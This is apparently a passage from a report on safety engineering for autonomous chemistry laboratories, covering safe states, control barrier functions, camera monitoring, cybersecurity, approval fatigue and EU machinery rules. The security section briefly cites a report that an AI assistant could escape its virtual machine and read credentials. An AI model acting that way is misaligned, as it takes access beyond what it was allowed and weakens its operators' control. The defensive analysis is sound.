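A watchdog timer sits on the device and acts when the control computer stops communicating, the reverse of the heartbeat check described earlier. Its time limit should depend on how fast the danger grows. A 500-watt heater that is stuck on warms 500 grams of a watery mixture by about 14 °C per minute. A ten-second watchdog would limit the rise to about 2.4 °C, while a five-minute one would allow about 72 °C.

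Some processes happen too fast for any of these measures to work. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which takes a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. The design has to provide the protection, for example by limiting the energy available. Rupture discs and relief valves on pressure vessels work similarly, because the pressure itself opens them.

### When cutting the power is the wrong stop

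Cutting the power in an emergency can create a new danger. A robot arm may sag or drop what it is holding, so the Illinois guide calls for brakes that prevent this. Stopping immediately can also leave a hazard in place. Wattoo and colleagues warn that when RABIT halts an experiment, it could leave the arm holding a volatile substance where a person might bump into it.

Reactions that release heat are harder to stop safely. Suppose a flask holds 500 grams of mixture at 60 °C and must stay below 75 °C. The peroxide already in it releases heat at 150 watts, and the cooling system removes 200 watts. If the robot stops adding peroxide but keeps cooling, the mixture cools by about 1.4 °C per minute. If someone cuts all power, the cooling stops too, and the mixture warms by 4.3 °C per minute. It reaches 75 °C in three and a half minutes, or sooner, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

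The laboratory has to choose a safe state before the run, which is a condition in which people can leave the equipment and materials without the danger increasing. Each device needs its own safe setting and a way to reach or keep it if the power fails.

| Device | Safe state | What happens in a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Peroxide pump | Stopped | A spring closes the valve |
| Heater | Off | The heater loses power |
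| Stirrer | Running | A battery takes over |
| Cooling | Running | A battery takes over |
| Fume hood fan | Running | An emergency supply takes over |
| Robot arm | Still | Brakes engage |
| Gripper | Closed on the vial | A spring holds it shut |

The batteries have to last until the danger has passed. If the unreacted peroxide can still release 100 kilojoules, releasing it at 150 watts takes at least 11 minutes, and longer in practice because the reaction slows as the peroxide runs out. An hour of battery power would leave a reasonable margin. One safe state may not suit every emergency. If the arm has trapped someone, locked brakes are the wrong response. The Illinois guide recommends that people be able to move the arm by hand without power where possible.

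*Safe-SDL* recommends a better design, in which the amounts are chosen so that the temperature stays within safe limits even if cooling fails completely. Warming this mixture from 60 to 75 °C takes about 31 kilojoules. If the unreacted peroxide in the flask can never release more heat than that, the mixture can't pass 75 °C, provided the heater is off and the heat doesn't set off another reaction. An agent that doubles the peroxide in a recipe invalidates this calculation, so such a change should require a new safety review.

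### Borrowing from self-driving cars

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares self-driving laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and argues that safety must become a top research priority as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry, because accidents could range from near misses to catastrophic failures.

The comparison with cars is useful but limited. A car in trouble can often pull over and stop, while a reacting mixture keeps releasing heat. Cars of the same model also drive similar roads for millions of kilometres, whereas a research laboratory may change its procedure every week, so experience with one reaction may be little help in predicting the next.

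*Safe-SDL* takes one of its main ideas, the operational design domain, from vehicle standards. This is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to run on its own, such as motorways in dry weather for a car. For the flask, the conditions might be a temperature below 75 °C, a working stirrer, a running hood and a list of approved ingredients. The domain can also include legal limits, such as the amount of solvent a fire code allows. If the laboratory no longer meets these conditions, automatic operation has to stop or change.

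Checking whether the flask is still below 75 °C isn't enough, because at 74.9 °C it may already be too late to prevent an overshoot. A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how fast the system may approach the boundary. *Safe-SDL* gives the general mathematics, but a single variable shows the idea. Let *T* be the temperature, and define the safety margin as

*h* = 75 − *T*

The flask is safe as long as *h* is zero or more. The controller then enforces the rule

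rate of temperature rise ≤ γ × *h*

where γ is a constant that the designers choose. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by 2 °C per minute at 55 °C but not at all at 75 °C. A larger γ lets the heater run harder for longer, but then requires a sharper correction near the limit.

To apply the rule, the controller needs a model of the flask. Suppose the reaction now releases 50 watts and the flask loses 100 watts to its surroundings. Warming the mixture by 1 °C per minute takes about 35 watts. The agent asks for 200 watts of heating.

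| Temperature | Permitted rise per minute | Heater power the controller allows |
|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 2 °C | 120 W |
| 65 °C | 1 °C | 85 W |
| 70 °C | 0.5 °C | 67 W |
| 75 °C | 0 °C | 50 W |

The controller changes the agent's command only as much as safety requires. At 70 °C, it reduces a request for 200 watts to 67 but lets a request for 40 watts through unchanged. With several variables, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the agent's. *Safe-SDL* places this controller on dedicated hardware close to the equipment so it keeps working if the planning software fails.

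If the assumptions hold, the mathematics guarantees that a flask that starts below 75 °C stays there. But each assumption can fail.

The model can be wrong. If the reaction releases 150 watts instead of 50, the controller still allows 50 watts of heating at 75 °C, and the mixture is warming by almost 3 °C per minute when it passes the limit.

The sensor can be wrong too. If the probe reads 5 °C too low, the controller holds the flask below 80 °C instead of 75 °C. Setting the limit at 70 °C would allow for an error of that size, but not for a probe that has slipped out of the flask.

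The equipment also has to be able to remove heat fast enough to satisfy the rule. If the reaction releases 250 watts and the flask can lose only 100, the flask warms by 4.3 °C per minute even with the heater off, so no heater setting satisfies the rule at 70 °C. This can happen if unreacted peroxide has built up. A better barrier function would include the amount of unreacted peroxide as a second variable, so that the addition stops early.

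Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, can rule out some programming errors in the controller. According to *Safe-SDL*, such proofs usually cover only a small part of a system's code and leave out parts such as sensor drivers and communications. Version 1.0 of the paper presents a framework but no trial of the whole system, and leaves deployment results to later versions. It lists what a trial should measure, including incidents per operating hour, safe actions wrongly blocked and the time from detecting a hazard to responding.

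### Accidents on record

Detailed accounts of accidents in automated laboratories are scarce. *Safe-SDL* lists overheated reactions, robot collisions, incompatible reagents and breaches of biological containment, but it names no laboratory or date for them. It proposes an international reporting system like those in aviation and nuclear power.

The Glasgow peroxide reaction described earlier, which ran away when the robot heated it to 85 °C, is one of the better-documented cases. Wattoo and colleagues report a more ordinary one from the Hein Lab, where the glass door of a dosing device has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. The device's own software couldn't prevent this because the mistake involved two machines, the door and the arm.

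The University of Delaware's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes a reaction that exploded overnight in a fume hood in a conventional laboratory. The explosion ignited other material in the hood, including a solvent that fuelled the fire. Three sprinkler heads ran for about two and a half hours and added water damage. The researcher had reportedly done the reaction before with the same apparatus, but the university later found that the reaction needed a high-pressure reactor. An AI agent that relied on earlier successes could make the same mistake.

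*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a 2025 policy review, notes that these laboratories typically use small quantities of reagents, which limits the scale of most incidents. The Delaware fire suggests that this limit holds only if nothing else nearby can burn. The review adds that small quantities offer less protection in biology, because an escaped organism can multiply.

The closest documented parallel for fires involving mobile robots comes from the warehouses of Ocado, a British online grocer. According to Robotics 24/7's *Five Robotics Failures and What Developers Can Learn From Them*, a fire destroyed one of its distribution centres in 2019, reportedly after an electrical fault in a battery charger. In 2021, three robots collided at another site and started a second fire. ExtremeTech's *Robot Collision Sets London Warehouse Ablaze, Delays Orders* (2021) reports cancelled orders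 but no injuries. Robotics 24/7 suggests that measures Ocado took after the first fire may have saved the second building, which would mean that containment helped after collision avoidance failed.

### Cameras that watch people

Cameras can look for dangers that smoke detectors and gate switches miss, such as a person lying on the floor. Chemist Eye, from the Liverpool group that built LIRA, uses colour and depth cameras to find people and infrared cameras to watch hot equipment. A vision-language model checks whether each person is upright and wearing a lab coat. If someone has no coat, the system freezes the mobile robots, plays spoken warnings and messages staff after ten minutes. If it finds a person on the floor or a spot hotter than 55 °C, it alerts staff and tries to move the robots out of the way.

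*Chemist Eye* first reported 97% accuracy in spotting hazards (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The journal version (2026) reports 88%, after further tests on 900 pictures that showed up to three people, some partly hidden. The table compares two vision-language models and a conventional program that tracks body position.

| Result on the harder pictures | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-Phi3 | Body tracker |
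|---|---|---|---|
| People on the floor correctly identified | 98% | 97% | 63% |
| People not on the floor correctly identified | 75% | 83% | 98% |
| Missing lab coats correctly identified | 86% | 77% | Not tested |
| Time to judge posture | 18 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.009 seconds |

The language models rarely missed a person on the floor, but they raised many false alarms. If LLaVA-Phi3 checked one picture of an upright person every minute and wrongly flagged 17% of them, it would raise about ten false alarms an hour.

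The system is also too slow to prevent collisions. A person walks about 1.6 metres per second and could cover 19 metres in the 12 seconds that LLaVA-Phi3 takes. A light curtain, which stops a robot when someone breaks a beam, is much better suited to preventing collisions. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues consider a delay of 3 to 10 seconds acceptable for finding someone on the floor. They warn that a solvent fire could spread before the robots reach safety, even though the infrared reading arrives in only about 0.3 seconds.

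Choosing where to send the robots was even harder. When LLaVA-7B saw only a map of a simulated fire, its choices were acceptable in 7 of 20 trials. Adding a list of all possible positions reduced that to 3 of 20, and some choices put robots close to the fire. When ordinary software first removed the dangerous positions from the list, the model succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, so most of the safety came from the filter. The reported 95% success rate for these decisions also comes from the best set-ups with such help.

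All the tests used recorded scenes and simulated hazards, since starting fires near people and robots would have been unethical. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues write that Chemist Eye is "not yet ready for full-scale use as a safety system". They intend it to supplement fire alarms and emergency shut-offs, and they think these models are better suited to alerting people than to making safety decisions.

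### Who can send a command, and who can fake a reading

The layers described so far mainly protect against faults and mistakes, but an attacker can cause the same dangers on purpose. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* warns that someone could manipulate a compromised laboratory into making hazardous compounds. Each device therefore needs to confirm who sent a command and whether the sender has permission. This is especially important for cloud laboratories, which take orders over the internet. *Safe-SDL* cites Emerald Cloud Lab, which uses authentication and encryption and checks commands against authorised experiments.

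eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement of Anthropic's new driver standard covered physical safeguards but gave no details on authentication, permissions, network isolation or audit logs. The agent itself can also be a risk. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* cites an earlier report that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant, could escape its virtual machine and read credentials on a Mac. A laboratory should therefore keep its equipment credentials off the computer where the agent runs.

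False readings can be as dangerous as false commands. An attacker who holds the flask's temperature reading constant could make the flask overheat, as the stuck sensor described earlier could. A digital signature can show which device sent a reading and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether the reading is true. For example, a probe lying on the bench instead of in the flask can still send correctly signed values.

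An action and its confirmation should therefore never depend on the same network. If the heater, its thermometer and the alarm all use one network, an intruder could turn up the heat, report a normal temperature and silence the alarm. In Chemist Eye, for example, the cameras and robots communicate through one Wi-Fi router and one coordinating computer. Someone who took over that computer might control the robots and hide the result from the monitoring system, and a router failure could disable both the robots and the monitoring.

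If the checks failed, a thermostat wired directly to the heater, with its own probe and no network connection, would still cut the heat. Its limit should be adjustable only by hand at the device.

### When approval becomes a habit

Human approval is another layer of protection, but it becomes less effective the more often it is requested. At QuEra, requests for approval left experiments idle overnight. Requests can also do harm when someone answers promptly but without reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request is dangerous. Spending 20 seconds reading each request would take more than an hour. Someone who approved them all unread would be right 99.5% of the time, so the record would show no sign of a problem before an accident.

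*Safe-SDL* warns that human oversight can turn into rubber-stamping as laboratories become faster and more complex, and that too much information makes operators less vigilant. It describes Osprey, a control framework that asks a person to approve a whole plan before any hardware moves. The plan shows how the steps depend on one another, what they need and how safe they appear to be. Reviewing one plan carefully probably gives more protection than quickly approving 200 single steps, but the plan may no longer fit if conditions change during the run.

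A laboratory can check whether reviewers still catch bad requests by occasionally adding a harmless test request that they should refuse. If reviewers approve most of these tests, the laboratory should send them fewer requests overall or give them clearer information.

*Safe-SDL* also recommends giving a system more independence only after it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of operations, and revoking it automatically after an accident. But 300 operations without an incident show only that the incident rate is probably below about 1%. That limit may be low enough for spilled buffer but not for fires. A laboratory can't wait for experience to accumulate when accidents could be severe, so it has to rely on physical limits and interlocks, which no routine approval should be able to switch off.

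### The rules from 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its essential requirements include sections on protection against corruption, the reliability of control systems and stopping machinery.

According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess six higher-risk categories of machinery and components. The two that concern AI are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can no longer rely on their own declaration alone for these two categories.

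TNW suggests that a file in Anthropic's driver format could count as a regulated safety component if it limits a robot arm's speed. The limit may well serve a safety function, but a fixed number in a file doesn't learn, so it wouldn't belong in the machine-learning categories just because an agent reads it. A camera model that decides when to stop a robot is more likely to belong there, although it is less clear whether a model that no longer changes after training counts as "self-evolving".

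The EU's AI Act was going to add further duties for AI in machinery, but in May 2026 a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, explain that the European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation, so the regulation could apply for about a year and a half without them. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. A laboratory robot with a camera-based stop could also fail without leaving investigators a record of the cause.

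Technical standards cover much of the everyday engineering, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots and IEC 61010 for electrical equipment used for measurement, control and laboratory work. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia add that laboratories need a formal safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use, if they run unattended or if people and robots share a space. They also recommend monitoring robots' speed and distance from people, limiting contact force and testing the stop functions.

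A certified robot arm doesn't make the whole platform safe. The manufacturer can test how quickly the arm stops, but only the laboratory knows that the arm will carry an open vial of solvent past a hotplate. A laboratory that builds or combines its own equipment should check which rules apply, because it may have taken on some of the manufacturer's duties.
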